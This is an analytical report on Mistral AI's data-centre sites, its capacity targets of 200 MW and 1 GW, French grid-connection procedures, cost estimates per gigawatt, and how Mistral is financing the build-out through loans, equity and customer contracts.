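Mistral has one data centre known to be running, at Bruyères-le-Châtel south of Paris, with up to 44 MW of capacity. Two smaller sites, at Les Ulis near Paris and Borlänge in Sweden, would bring the total to about 77 MW. Mistral wants 200 MW by the end of 2027 and up to 1 GW by 2030, but it has not named sites for most of that capacity. Data centres drawing 1 GW would use only about 2% as much electricity as France consumes in a year. Grid connections are harder to secure than the electricity itself, and a large new site can wait years for one.

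### Bruyères-le-Châtel

Mistral supplies the chips for a data centre in Bruyères-le-Châtel, a commune of just over 3,000 people about 40 km from Paris. The data centre belongs to Eclairion, a French company that builds in separate modules and so can add capacity in stages. According to Data Center Dynamics, the four-hectare site offers up to 60 MW. Mistral uses it mainly for training. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks on Mistral's $830 million loan, says that customers will also train models there and that the site will handle inference as well.

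Reports of a 40 MW site and a 44 MW site almost certainly describe this one place. The lower figure goes back to March 2025, when insideHPC's *Fluidstack and Eclairion to Deliver 18K GPU Supercomputer in France* (2025) described a planned 40 MW cluster of 18,000 GPUs. The higher figure dates from the bank loan a year later, when Mistral said the 13,800 chips it was financing would raise its available computing power to 44 MW (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU NVIDIA*). The Next Web listed the 44 MW facility and a 40 MW cluster at Eclairion separately. But Linklaters places the chips bought with the loan at Bruyères, and the two together would need 84 MW on a site that offers 60 MW.

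The chip counts also suggest a single site. The 4,000 GPUs that trained Large 4 and the 13,800 from the loan add up to 17,800, close to the 18,000 in the original plan. At 400 GPUs per megawatt, they would need about 44.5 MW. Mistral probably installed a first batch of roughly 4,000 and borrowed to buy the rest.

NVIDIA gave a different account in mid-2026, writing that Mistral's first deployment was already operating with 18,000 of the older GB200 systems. If each "system" is one GPU, adding the 13,800 newer chips would take the site to nearly 80 MW, but NVIDIA more likely repeated the planned total. It also described the 44 MW data centre as still under construction, although Linklaters had expected the new chips to start operating in the second quarter. SiliconANGLE (2026) had reported only that the site would come online later in the year. So Mistral could have been running at most 44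 MW there when it announced the ECUs in August.

Fluidstack, the London-based cloud company that was supposed to deliver the cluster, seems to have dropped out. By September 2025, a trade feature republished by BeBeez named the French cloud provider Scaleway as Mistral's partner at the site, alongside Eclairion. In March 2026, Laurent cited a Bloomberg report that Fluidstack was turning away from France to invest in the United States. That report was about a different project, a $10 billion data centre at Bosquel in northern France, so it doesn't establish when or why Fluidstack left Bruyères. The project continued, but the full cluster was not ready by the end of 2025. Fluidstack had promised it for that year.

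### Les Ulis

In May 2026 Mistral announced a 10 MW data centre at Les Ulis, in the same department as Bruyères. VentureBeat (2026) reported that it would handle inference and open in the third quarter. At the start of June, Digital Realty, an American company that rents out data-centre space, announced that it would host a 10 MW cluster for Mistral at its Paris South campus (Alsop, 2026, *Mistral AI leverages Digital Realty to expand its AI services across Europe*). Structure Research's *Mistral AI deploys with Digital Realty in Paris, France* (2026) reports that the cluster is in Les Ulis and is for inference. The town, size and purpose all match, so the two announcements describe the same 10 MW.

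A campus near Paris suits inference, where response time matters, and Digital Realty's site already has direct network links to many potential customers. Renting there also let Mistral plan to open within about four months of the announcement, far less time than it would need to build a data center and connect it to the grid. Mistral does not appear to have confirmed that the site has opened.

### Borlänge

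In February 2026 Mistral and the Swedish operator EcoDataCenter announced a data centre in Borlänge, Mistral's first site outside France, with a planned capacity of 23 MW. According to Capacity's *Mistral AI and EcoDataCenter launch Sweden AI data centre project* (2026), EcoDataCenter would design, build and operate it, and Mistral would install Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. The partners plan to have it ready in 2027.

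The chips could leave more of the site's power for computing. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that water can cool them without being chilled first, and chillers use a lot of electricity. If the 23 MW covers the whole site, a PUE (total power divided by computing power) of 1.25 would leave about 18 MW for the racks, while a PUE of 1.1, which is plausible in a cold climate, would leave almost 21 MW. These PUE figures are illustrative, because EcoDataCenter has not published one for the project.

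At all three sites, another company provides the building and the cooling. When Mensch says that Mistral's long-term plan is to rely on capacity "we are building ourselves", he therefore seems to mean capacity that Mistral equips and runs. ECU buyers will depend on Mistral's landlords as well as on Mistral.

### The 1.4 GW campus at Fouju

Mistral is planning the 1.4 GW campus with Bpifrance, MGX and Nvidia through a joint venture called Campus AI (Campus IA in French). The four shareholders founded it in May 2025, according to École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025). They plan to build about a dozen data centres on 70 hectares at Fouju, a village near Melun, southeast of Paris.

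In January 2026, Campus AI signed a contract with RTE, the operator of France's high-voltage grid, for 240 MW by the end of 2027 and 700 MW before the end of 2029 (RTE, 2026). The equipment will eventually allow for 1,400 MW, but RTE has not set a date for that. Campus AI has since chosen the construction group Eiffage to build a substation. Switchgear Magazine reports that the first data centre should start operating in 2028, so the campus can't help Mistral reach its 2027 target.

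The project also faces opposition. *Bilan de la concertation* (Durand and Gillard, 2025), the official report on the public consultation, recorded objections to the loss of farmland, the demand for water and electricity, and the noise from cooling equipment and backup generators. Some participants doubted that a project majority-owned by foreign shareholders would make France more independent. Others worried that no future operator had firmly committed to using the buildings. Opponents had filed six legal challenges by October 2026, according to Blot's *Réduire l’empreinte environnementale et climatique d’un méga centre de données*.

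Mistral has not said whether its one-gigawatt target includes Campus AI. Counting the whole campus would make little sense, because its 1.4 GW would exceed the target by itself and Mistral is only one of four shareholders. Thibaud Desfossés, who runs Campus AI, calls it an "open platform", and NVIDIA lists it separately from Mistral's 200 MW plan.

Mistral could still rent part of Campus AI. In June 2026 the partners said the campus would give Mistral access to computing capacity "at scale across sites", as Gulf Today (2026) reported. Any capacity Mistral rents could reasonably count toward the gigawatt. If it took a third of the 700 MW due by the end of 2029, it would gain about 233 MW, three times the total at its other sites. Some ECU buyers might object, since Mistral promised them access to "Mistral-built infrastructure", but Mistral already uses other companies' buildings at Bruyères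 and Les Ulis.

| Site | Capacity | Chips | Building owner | Main use | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel | 44 MW | GB200 and GB300 | Eclairion | Training | Running, at least in part |
| Les Ulis | 10 MW | Undisclosed | Digital Realty | Inference | Due in the third quarter of 2026; opening unconfirmed |
| Borlänge | 23 MW | Vera Rubin | EcoDataCenter | Training and inference, though Mistral has given no split | Due in 2027 |
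| Fouju | 1,400 MW planned; Mistral's share undisclosed | Undisclosed | Campus AI | Training and inference | First data centre due in 2028; six legal challenges |

### From 77 MW to 200 MW

Without Fouju, Mistral's sites add up to 77 MW:

44 MW + 10 MW + 23 MW = 77 MW

That leaves 123 MW to find, equip and switch on by the end of 2027. The 123 MW is approximate because Laurent describes the 44 MW as power for computing equipment, while the other two figures could include cooling.

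Mistral does not appear to have named another European site by early December 2026. Under a July agreement, Microsoft will use part of Mistral's expanded European capacity for its own cloud and AI services, according to AAP's *Microsoft and Mistral expand strategic partnership*. Dastin reported in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that Azure customers will use Mistral's French data centres. Mistral's two French sites total only 54 MW, and it needs much of that for its own models, so it probably plans more French capacity than it has announced.

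Other recent announcements add nothing definite. In June, Campus AI's owners raised their ambition to 3 GW across France and said they would soon choose a second site, but they don't seem to have named it. In August, Mistral agreed to explore using HUMAIN's data centres to meet demand in and around Saudi Arabia, but capacity there would fall outside a European target. Mensch said the September funding round would pay for data centres, but he didn't give locations.

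Mistral's record suggests that 200 MW is possible but difficult. It revealed its plans for Bruyères in February 2025 and had machines doing live work there a year later, in a data centre Eclairion had already opened. If it can lease similar space now, it could equip a site before the end of 2027. But to reach 200 MW, it would need almost three more sites the size of Bruyères, all at about the same time. A site that still lacks a building and a grid connection would almost certainly be too late. If Mistral can't say by mid-2027 where the missing 123 MW will be, it is unlikely to reach 200 MW on time.

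### From 200 MW to a gigawatt

To go from 200 MW at the end of 2027 to 1 GW at the end of 2030, Mistral would have to add about 267 MW a year, equal to roughly six sites the size of Bruyères. It is unlikely to get there by leasing 10 MW at a time, so it will probably need at least one very large campus, at Fouju or elsewhere. The phrase "up to 1 GW" also allows Mistral to build much less.

The target is not especially large by American standards. The developer Crusoe designed the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, for about 1.2 GW and planned to finish it in 2026. Mistral hopes to have slightly less than that across all of Europe in 2030. Its Bruyères site, at 44 MW, has less than one twenty-fifth of the capacity designed for Abilene.

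### How much electricity would a gigawatt use?

A year has 8,760 hours, so a gigawatt of demand running without a break would use:

1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 GWh = 8.76 TWh

France consumes about 450 TWh a year, so this is roughly 1.9% of the national total. The campaign group Data for Good estimates that a 400 MW data centre planned in the Gironde, in southwestern France, would use as much electricity a year as 730,000 households (Loupia, 2026, *Un seul data center girondin pèserait 92 % de la puissance du Sud-Ouest*). On the same basis, a gigawatt would match the use of about 1.8 million households.

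Annual electricity use depends on how Mistral defines its one-gigawatt target. If the gigawatt is the power reaching the racks, and cooling and losses add 25%, annual use would be nearly 11 TWh. If it covers the whole site and the computers average 80% of full load, annual use would be about 7 TWh. Some of the demand will be in Sweden or other countries.

France could supply that much. In 2024 it exported about 89 TWh more electricity than it imported, ten times what a gigawatt of data centres would use in a year. But a national surplus doesn't help a site if the local lines and substations can't carry the extra load. Data centres also use a lot of power in one place. According to Loupia, the Gironde project alone would make up 92% of data-centre capacity in the southwest.

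### How a large site gets a grid connection

A small French data centre can usually connect to the local distribution network. The largest one in the Lyon area plans to expand to just 8.4 MW, according to Bada (2026), in *Le plus grand datacenter du Rhône veut doubler sa taille*. The projects waiting for RTE typically want 100 to 200 MW each, and connecting one of those is a construction project of its own. The usual steps are:

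1. The developer finds land and applies to RTE. RTE studies whether nearby lines and substations can carry the load, then proposes a connection with an estimated cost and date.
2. The developer accepts the proposal and pays a deposit, which secures the project's place in the queue.
3. RTE studies the route and its effects on the environment, and the developer and RTE consult the public. At Fouju the first consultation lasted six weeks. A second one, on the electrical connection, is open only to local authorities and other interested parties, under the supervision of the prefect, the state's local representative.
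4. The developer applies for a building permit and an environmental authorisation. RTE may also need a declaration of public utility, which lets the state override landowners who refuse to allow a line across their land.
5. RTE and the developer sign a connection contract, and RTE builds the line and any new substation. The developer builds the equipment on its own side.
6. RTE tests the connection and supplies power, often raising the limit in stages as the data centres open.

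Some of these steps overlap, and developers sometimes sign the contract before they have every permit. For the highest-voltage lines, the whole process often takes five years or more. Amazon's cloud business has warned of seven-year delays in Europe, according to Capacity.

To shorten the wait, RTE introduced a "fast track" for a limited number of sites that can already support a heavy load. France announced it in February 2025, and the energy regulator approved it that spring. Fouju was the first site to get a contract. RTE will start with a temporary connection so the developer can begin using power before the permanent substation is complete.

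Even so, Fouju won't get its first 240 MW until almost two years after the contract and more than two and a half years after the owners announced the project. It won't have 700 MW until nearly four years after the contract. Those are the times under the accelerated procedure, for a project partly owned by a state bank. A large site that entered the ordinary queue today could easily fail to get a connection by 2030. If Mistral is to build a gigawatt by then, it will have to put most of the capacity at sites that already have a connection, are well advanced in the queue or qualify for the accelerated procedure.

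World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity* reported that the French utility EDF had identified four sites on its own land for data centres. Failed projects can also free up grid capacity for other developers, who might still have to apply for their own permits.

Lawsuits could add further delays. *Data centers* (Jiménez Arandia, Saliou and colleagues, 2026) describes how disputes over these projects are moving to the courts. In France, a challenge to a building permit doesn't automatically stop construction, but banks often hesitate to lend until the case is over. Durand and Gillard asked Campus AI to allow for such cases in its timetable. RTE could therefore deliver power to Fouju on time, before a data centre is ready to use it.

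The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, lists delays in grid connections among the limits on the growth of data centres, along with shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging, the step in which manufacturers assemble processors and memory into a finished component. Asianet Newsable, in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), reported that planned projects in Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support, so Mistral can't assume that moving north would let it avoid the French queue. It will also have to compete for transformers and chips with American companies that place much larger orders. Samsung, a major memory manufacturer, led Mistral's September funding round, which might help Mistral get memory, but neither company has announced a guaranteed supply.

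### Should France reserve cheap power for European AI companies?

In July 2026, Mensch responded to the competition for electricity by urging France to give domestic and European AI companies priority for its low-cost nuclear power, according to *Mistral AI urges France to reserve cheap power for European AI firms* (Chang, 2026). Mistral argued that control of infrastructure is one of Europe's few relative strengths in AI. If France sells cheap electricity to American companies, they can use it to run AI services and sell those back to Europeans at a much higher price, so most of the value ends up abroad. *France’s energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it* (Stan, 2026) presents this as a decision about who gets access to the electricity.

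The argument is stronger for grid connections than for the electricity itself. France has a surplus of electricity over the year, so a sale to an American company need not leave Mistral without any. But if that company takes the last 400 MW available at a good site, a European developer may have to wait years for another. Speculative projects lengthen the wait when they hold places in the queue that they never use. Fluidstack's retreat from Bosquel also shows that a foreign investor can sign an agreement with the French government and then change its mind.

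Cheaper electricity would help Mistral less than the request suggests. A discount of €20 per megawatt-hour on 8.76 TWh would save about €175 million a year, which is a lot for Mistral today but small next to the roughly $50 billion that Mensch says a gigawatt costs to build. The discount would not offset the high cost of chips or get a data centre connected to the grid.

Favouring European-owned companies for grid connections could also break EU law, which generally prevents a member state from treating a company established in the EU worse because its owners are foreign. Grid operators must also offer access on non-discriminatory terms. American cloud companies have European subsidiaries that could challenge an outright preference. A discount for chosen companies could count as state aid, which usually needs the European Commission's approval. France would find it easier to defend a rule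 that, regardless of nationality, favoured projects ready to build or took unused places away from developers.

Such a preference would also contradict French policy. The government has spent years inviting foreign companies to build data centres. By its own count, it had secured €110 billion for digital infrastructure by September 2025, according to BeBeez. Xavier Piechaczyk, who heads RTE, said the country's abundant low-carbon electricity attracts French, European and international companies. Foreign customers also help cover the power system's fixed costs by paying for electricity and grid access. If France turned them away, it could lose that income without gaining enough European projects to replace it.

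Mistral's partnerships make it hard to separate European computing from foreign computing. MGX and Nvidia are shareholders in Campus AI, and Microsoft has agreed to use part of Mistral's European capacity. If France reserved cheap power for Mistral, some of it would run Microsoft's services. To prevent that, the government would have to check who was using the computers, not just who had signed the electricity contract, and Mistral might then lose one of its largest customers.

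## What would one gigawatt cost, and where is the money coming from?

One gigawatt of AI data centres would probably cost $38 billion to $50 billion (about €32 billion to €43 billion at $1.17 to the euro). Between March and September 2026 Mistral raised about €3.7 billion in bank loans and new equity. If all of it went on data centres, it would pay for roughly half of the 200 MW planned for the end of 2027, or about a tenth of the gigawatt. Microsoft has promised billions more as a customer, but the exact amount is undisclosed.

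### Where the $50 billion comes from

A committee of the French National Assembly questioned Mensch under oath on 12 May 2026 about the country's dependence on foreign technology. He said that creating 1 GW takes $50 billion of investment over five years, or about $10 billion a year, and that the capacity would then bring in about $20 billion a year, a gross margin of around 50% (official record, Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026).

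Mensch gave no breakdown of the $50 billion, and it may cover more than construction. A 50% gross margin on $20 billion leaves $10 billion a year for the direct costs of serving customers, including electricity, or $50 billion over five years. Mensch put electricity at about 10% of the total cost. If the $50 billion is that five-year total, about $5 billion of it would be for electricity and $45 billion for buildings and machines. But later in the hearing he spoke of a company investing $50 billion "to build" a gigawatt, which suggests the figure covers only construction and equipment.

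### Where the $38 billion comes from

The lower estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large data centres using satellite images and building permits. Its *Methodology* gives $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. Epoch AI has already revised the total once. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) put it at $44 billion, including $30 billion for computer hardware.

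Epoch AI has no stake in Mistral's plans, but its model describes an American data centre. Epoch started from an older model of a 100 MW site, scaled it up to 1 GW and filled it with Nvidia's GB200 racks. It took construction costs from an index of major US markets and assumed that a hyperscaler owns the site and that all the power comes from the grid. Mistral buys far fewer chips than Microsoft or Google, so it probably gets smaller discounts.

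Epoch AI's $38 billion figure is also for a gigawatt that reaches the racks. For a gigawatt measured at the site's grid connection, the figure falls to about $30 billion. Mistral's target could mean either, a difference of about $8 billion in cost.

If Mensch's figure includes electricity, it is fairer to compare it with the yearly cost of owning and running a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that cost at $8.5 billion a year for 1 GW, including energy, staff, maintenance, taxes and the cost of capital. That is 15% below Mensch's $10 billion a year, a smaller gap than the 24% by which $38 billion falls short of $50 billion.

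Newer chips explain some of the remaining gap. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate of about 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, or $32 billion for the racks alone. Mistral plans to install Vera Rubin chips in Sweden, so this estimate is closer to what it will buy than a model based on GB200s. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, the brokerage Bernstein puts the cost of a gigawatt at $35 billion, at the low end of estimates, while Nvidia puts it at $50 billion to $60 billion.

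| Estimate | Cost of 1 GW | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | $35 billion | Chips, power equipment, cooling and the rest of the data centre |
| Epoch AI | $38 billion | Servers, networking, building, land and utility works |
| Vera Rubin estimate | Up to $47 billion | Construction and hardware, with the newer chips |
| Mensch | $50 billion over five years | No breakdown; may include electricity |
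| Swedish project, scaled up | About $61 billion (€52 billion) | Unclear; probably more than the 23 MW site |

### Why the Swedish project looks so expensive

Mistral's investment in Sweden is €1.2 billion, and the planned capacity at Borlänge is 23 MW:

€1,200 million ÷ 23 MW = about €52 million per MW

This is about $61 million per megawatt, well above Mensch's $50 million, but the investment probably covers more than those 23 MW. Tech.eu's *Mistral boss calls for European unity in AI race* (2026) describes the data centre as part of the €1.2 billion. StorageNewsletter's *Mistral AI and EcoDataCenter Partner to Build AI-focused Data Center in Sweden* (2026), an edited press release, mentions data centres in the plural, as well as computing capacity and "localized AI capabilities".

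At $47 million per megawatt, 23 MW of Vera Rubin capacity would cost about €920 million. That would leave nearly €300 million for expenses such as rent, running costs or a later expansion. A small site can also cost more per megawatt than a large one. Mensch told the deputies that a transformer station takes up about the same space at 100 MW as at 1 GW, so a big campus spreads some of its costs over more megawatts. The Swedish figure is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a gigawatt, but it does suggest that Mistral's costs could exceed Epoch AI's estimate.

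### Chips, buildings and power equipment

Servers and networking make up about two thirds of Epoch AI's total. Epoch AI doesn't list power equipment separately, but Bernstein puts generators and turbines at about 6% of the cost of a data centre, transformers at 5% and uninterruptible power supplies, the batteries that bridge a power cut, at 4%. Applying those shares to Epoch AI's $38 billion gives a rough split:

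| Part | Cost for 1 GW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, including the chips, and networking | $26 billion | 68% |
| Main power equipment | About $6 billion | 15% |
| Building, land, cooling and other works | About $6 billion | 17% |

The table combines two models, so its last two rows could easily be off by a billion dollars or two. The first row matters most for Mistral, because it buys the servers but rents space in other companies' buildings. On Epoch AI's figures, Mistral would need about $26 billion up front for a gigawatt, instead of $38 billion.

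If Mistral rented the buildings, it would still pay for them over time. Epoch AI converts the cost of a facility into a yearly charge of 13%, which covers wear and the return investors expect. On $12 billion, that comes to about $1.6 billion a year, and a landlord would probably want at least as much in rent. Renting would reduce the sum Mistral has to raise before opening, but Mistral would owe the rent even if customers were slow to arrive.

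### What would selling the whole gigawatt bring in?

Mistral reportedly expects more than €2 billion in revenue over five years from the 23 MW in Sweden. There seems to be no public first-hand source for this number. Taken at face value, it gives:

- Per megawatt: €2,000 million ÷ 5 years ÷ 23 MW = about €17 million a year.
- For 1 GW: about €17.4 million × 1,000 MW × 5 years = about €87 billion.

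The €87 billion figure is extrapolated from one small site that has not opened. Mensch's testimony is a better source, and his figure of $20 billion a year gives nearly the same total, $100 billion (about €85 billion) over five years.

Both totals assume that Mistral sells all of the capacity for five full years without cutting its prices. But Mistral would open the sites in stages and needs some of the machines itself. Mensch said that training models takes tens of megawatts. If Mistral kept 100 MW for itself, the €87 billion would fall to €78 billion. Lower token prices could reduce that figure much further, although better chips would also let Mistral produce more tokens.

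The price also depends on the product. Elsewhere in the hearing, Mensch put the price of renting half a GPU, which he counted as one kilowatt, at €10,000 a year. At that price, a gigawatt would earn €10 billion a year, or €50 billion over five years, far less than his other figure implies. He didn't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that customers pay more for finished AI services than for bare hardware, because the price must also cover the models and software.

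Mistral's profit would depend heavily on how long the computer equipment lasts. Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly cost, $8.5 billion, would rise to about $13 billion if the equipment lasted only three years and fall to $7 billion if it lasted seven. Renting out a gigawatt at Mensch's price would bring in about $11.7 billion a year. With a three-year life, Mistral would lose more than $1 billion a year at that price, but if annual revenue were $20 billion it would still make about $7 billion, before paying for research.

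Mensch said that a company investing $50 billion in a gigawatt needs to get $100 billion back, and that its customers must gain $200 billion in value for that to work. He said the industry had "not completely" reached that balance. But he rejected the idea of a bubble, arguing that customers were asking for more tokens than they had planned to use and that suppliers were failing to meet the demand.

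If Mistral had sold all the capacity in August for the extrapolated €87 billion, split evenly among the five anchor buyers, each would have paid about €3.5 billion a year, more than a tenth of ASML's sales in 2025. Mistral's annual revenue would have been over €17 billion, about twenty times the rate it expects to reach at the end of 2026.

### The money Mistral has raised

In March 2026, Mistral completed the $830 million loan, which Laurent reported as €722 million. The lenders were Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole CIB, HSBC, La Banque Postale, MUFG and Natixis. The loan is limited-recourse, meaning the banks expect repayment mainly from this project's income and have only a limited claim on the rest of Mistral. Linklaters called it the first such financing of GPU infrastructure in Europe.

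The loan comes to about $60,000 for each of the 13,800 chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that a hyperscaler buying a slightly older model would pay about $49,000 per chip, including its share of the server and network. The banks may therefore have covered most or all of the hardware. Some of the money may also have gone to installation, operation and maintenance, which Linklaters says the financing covers. The loan pays for Bruyères-le-Châtel and contributes little to the sites Mistral still has to find.

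The €3 billion equity round followed in September. According to Uffindell (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn to scale sovereign AI infrastructure*, Samsung co-led it with PSG Equity, an existing shareholder, and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the investment firm EQT manages. Mistral doesn't have to repay this money, so it can spend it more freely than a loan.

Mistral said the round would pay for research, capacity to train its models, infrastructure and expansion abroad, but didn't say how much would go to each. Mensch told the deputies in May that Mistral was spending a billion on research and development in 2026. At that rate, research alone could use up €3 billion in about three years if revenue covered none of it. Mistral may also have cash left from the €1.7 billion round that ASML led in 2025, but it has not disclosed how much.

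### The loan under review

The European Investment Bank (EIB), the European Union's public lender, is considering a loan of about €1 billion to Mistral for computing infrastructure in France and Sweden. Its project page, *TECH-EU MISTRAL AI GPU PROJECT FINANCING* (2026), published on 2 July, puts the project's total cost at about €3 billion, though the published amounts are indicative. The bank was still appraising the project in late July, the latest status known, and its board must approve the loan before the bank can sign it.

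The EIB is considering the loan because it thinks European companies have invested too little in this kind of infrastructure. In its view, they have held back because the initial cost is high and no one knows how strong demand will be or how long the equipment will stay useful. The same risks are reasons for the EIB to be cautious. A public bank can accept more risk than a commercial one, but it still has to judge whether Mistral can repay.

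The page doesn't name any sites, but Sweden almost certainly means Borlänge. If the whole €1.2 billion Swedish investment is part of the project, €1.8 billion is left for France. Mensch mentioned a plan for an 80 MW centre in France in 2027. At Epoch AI's $26 million per megawatt, its servers and networking would cost almost exactly €1.8 billion. That may be a coincidence, especially as Mistral would probably buy newer and more expensive chips. But an 80 MW site would raise the total from the 77 MW at known sites to 157 MW, which makes the 2027 target look more realistic.

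### What did Microsoft agree to pay for?

Microsoft is a customer for Mistral's computing capacity and took no new shares in July. La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) describes this customer role as more significant than Mistral's valuation. Press reports that call the role an "investment" are easy to misread. For example, Telecompaper's *Microsoft cements AI infrastructure alliance with Mistral in multibillion-dollar deal* describes an "investment commitment" that supports Mistral's expansion.

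Microsoft already owns shares in Mistral, so it also has some interest in the company's success beyond the computing it receives. Sharecast News (2026) listed it among Mistral's backers in February, but the size of its stake is undisclosed.

It is less clear when Microsoft pays. The Next Web wrote that the deal funds Vera Rubin chips for Mistral's European sites. If Microsoft pays in advance, Mistral can use the cash to buy the chips. If Microsoft pays monthly as it uses the machines, Mistral has to find the money elsewhere first, and Microsoft's payments help cover the cost later.

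The word "multibillion" is too vague to show how much capacity Microsoft would get. At Mensch's rental price, $2 billion would rent about 34 MW for five years, less than Mistral already has at Bruyères. Over the same period, $10 billion would rent about 170 MW, most of the capacity Mistral plans to have by the end of 2027. Microsoft might also get a discount for such a large order, and so more megawatts for the same money.

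| Source | Amount | Status | Type of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven banks | $830 million (€722 million) | Completed, March 2026 | Loan |
| Samsung and other investors | €3 billion | Raised, September 2026 | Equity |
| EIB | About €1 billion | Under appraisal in July 2026 | Possible loan |
| Microsoft | "Multibillion-dollar"; exact sum undisclosed | Agreed, July 2026 | Payments for capacity |
| Anchor group | Undisclosed | Agreed, August 2026 | Payments for capacity |

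### Which sums overlap?

Adding up every figure in the press would give Mistral far more money than it has. The EIB's €3 billion is the total cost of a project, and the bank would lend only €1 billion of it. Mistral has to find the other €2 billion, some of which could come from the September equity round. That round is also €3 billion, but the match is a coincidence, and counting both figures as funding could count some of the same money twice.

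The €1.2 billion for Sweden is also planned spending. Mistral could pay for it with equity, the EIB loan or money from Microsoft, so it does not add to the funds available.

Adding a customer's promised payments to a loan backed by them would also overstate Mistral's funds. If Microsoft promises $3 billion over several years and a bank lends Mistral $2 billion on the strength of that promise, Mistral has $2 billion to spend on data centres now, not $5 billion, and will use part of Microsoft's payments to repay the loan. The same applies to ECU buyers, unless they pay in advance.

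The landlords' money is also separate. EcoDataCenter, which owns the Borlänge site, borrowed SEK 6.7 billion (roughly €600 million) from Deutsche Bank to expand in the Nordic countries, according to INREV's *Areim-owned EcoDataCenter raises SEK 6.7 billion in debt financing* (2025). Some of it may pay for the building Mistral will use, but Mistral can't spend it on chips. Likewise, the tens of billions planned for the Campus AI site at Fouju come mostly from other investors. Mensch described Mistral's stake there as very small, and said part of the campus would supply Mistral and part would serve hyperscalers.

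### How much capacity could the known money buy?

The completed loan and the equity round total €3.72 billion, and the EIB loan would raise that to €4.72 billion. The table compares these sums with the cost of each stage, counting the capacity Mistral already has. The sums exclude Microsoft and the ECU buyers because their amounts are unknown.

| Basis for the cost | Cost of 200 MW | Covered (with EIB loan) | Cost of 1 GW | Covered (with EIB loan) |
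|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, servers and networking only | €4.4 billion | 84% (106%) | €22 billion | 17% (21%) |
| Epoch AI, whole data centre | €6.5 billion | 57% (73%) | €32 billion | 11% (15%) |
| Mensch | €8.5 billion | 44% (55%) | €43 billion | 9% (11%) |
| Swedish project, scaled up | €10.4 billion | 36% (45%) | €52 billion | 7% (9%) |

The servers-only row fits Mistral's habit of renting buildings, but it is too optimistic because it uses an American hyperscaler's prices and last year's chips and leaves out rent. All the percentages assume that the whole equity round goes on data centres. If half goes on research and expansion, only €2.2 billion of the money already raised is left for data centres. That would cover half of the 200 MW on the servers-only basis and about a quarter at Mensch's cost figure.

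Equity can fund more than these percentages suggest, because a company that puts in some of its own money can borrow the rest. If Mistral put €1.5 billion into new sites and borrowed twice that, it would have €4.5 billion. Together with the March loan, that would more than cover the servers for 200 MW, even at somewhat higher prices. Mistral can therefore probably finance the 2027 stage if it finds the sites and willing lenders.

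The other 800 MW is much harder to finance. The servers and networking alone would cost about €18 billion on Epoch AI's figures, and at Mensch's price the full cost would be about €34 billion. Spread over 2028 to 2030, that is €6 billion to €11 billion a year, or at least two funding rounds the size of September's every year. Investors who valued the whole company at about €21 billion are unlikely to supply that much in new shares. Mistral would have to borrow most of it, and lenders will want to know who has promised to pay for the capacity.

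## How does a customer's promise to buy help Mistral borrow?

A bank will usually lend more to a data centre, and charge less interest, if customers have already agreed to pay for its capacity. In the invented example below, a five-year contract raises the amount a project can borrow from about €140 million to about €200 million. ECUs could help Mistral borrow in this way, but the company has not disclosed most of the terms a bank would check, and no one appears to have lent against ECUs yet.

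### How project finance works

Repayment of an ordinary business loan depends on the whole company, so a bank lending to Mistral this way would have to judge its models, its research spending and its chances against much larger rivals. In project finance, the bank lends to a separate company that owns one set of assets, such as the GPUs at one site, and expects repayment from what those assets earn.

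The developer sets up this project company and puts in some of its own money. Customers sign offtake contracts, either with the project company or with the developer, which passes on its rights to the payments. Banks lend much of the remaining cost, relying on those contracts for repayment. They get security over the equipment, the contracts and the project company's shares, so they can take control if the company fails to pay.

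Once the data centre opens, customers' payments typically go into an account that the lenders monitor. The money covers running costs first, because a data centre that can't pay for electricity stops earning. Interest and loan repayments come next. Shareholders get whatever is left, so they take the first losses and keep any extra profit.

A limited-recourse loan, like the one Mistral took out in March 2026, protects the rest of the company if the site earns too little, so lenders have a strong reason to examine the project's income closely.

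### How much will a bank lend?

A bank wants a project to earn more than it owes, in case something goes wrong. The usual measure of that margin is the debt service cover ratio:

Cover ratio = cash available for debt ÷ debt payments due

The cash available is revenue minus running costs, and the payments due include both interest and repayments of the loan itself. At a ratio of 1.0, the project has exactly enough to pay the bank. Once the bank has chosen the ratio it wants, it can work out the largest loan the project can support:

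Loan = (annual cash ÷ ratio) × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r

Here r is the annual interest rate and n is the number of years, with equal payments at the end of each year. The first part gives the largest yearly payment the bank will allow. The rest converts those payments into the size of the loan they can repay with interest.

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay €100 million a year for five years, and the project's running costs are €30 million a year. The bank wants a ratio of 1.4 and charges 8% interest.

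- Cash available for debt: €100 million − €30 million = €70 million a year.
- Largest yearly payment: €70 million ÷ 1.4 = €50 million.
- Loan: €50 million × (1 − 1.08^−5) ÷ 0.08 = about €200 million.

The project would pay the bank €250 million over the five years, including about €50 million in interest. Shareholders would get the other €20 million a year.

If the project expected the same income but had no contract, the bank might ask for a ratio of 2.0. The largest yearly payment would then fall to €35 million and the loan to about €140 million, so shareholders would have to find another €60 million for the same machines. The bank would probably charge more interest too, which would reduce the loan a little further.

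The higher ratio protects the bank against a larger fall in rental prices. Revenue could drop by 20% with the €200 million loan, or by 35% with the smaller loan, before the project ran short of money for its payments.

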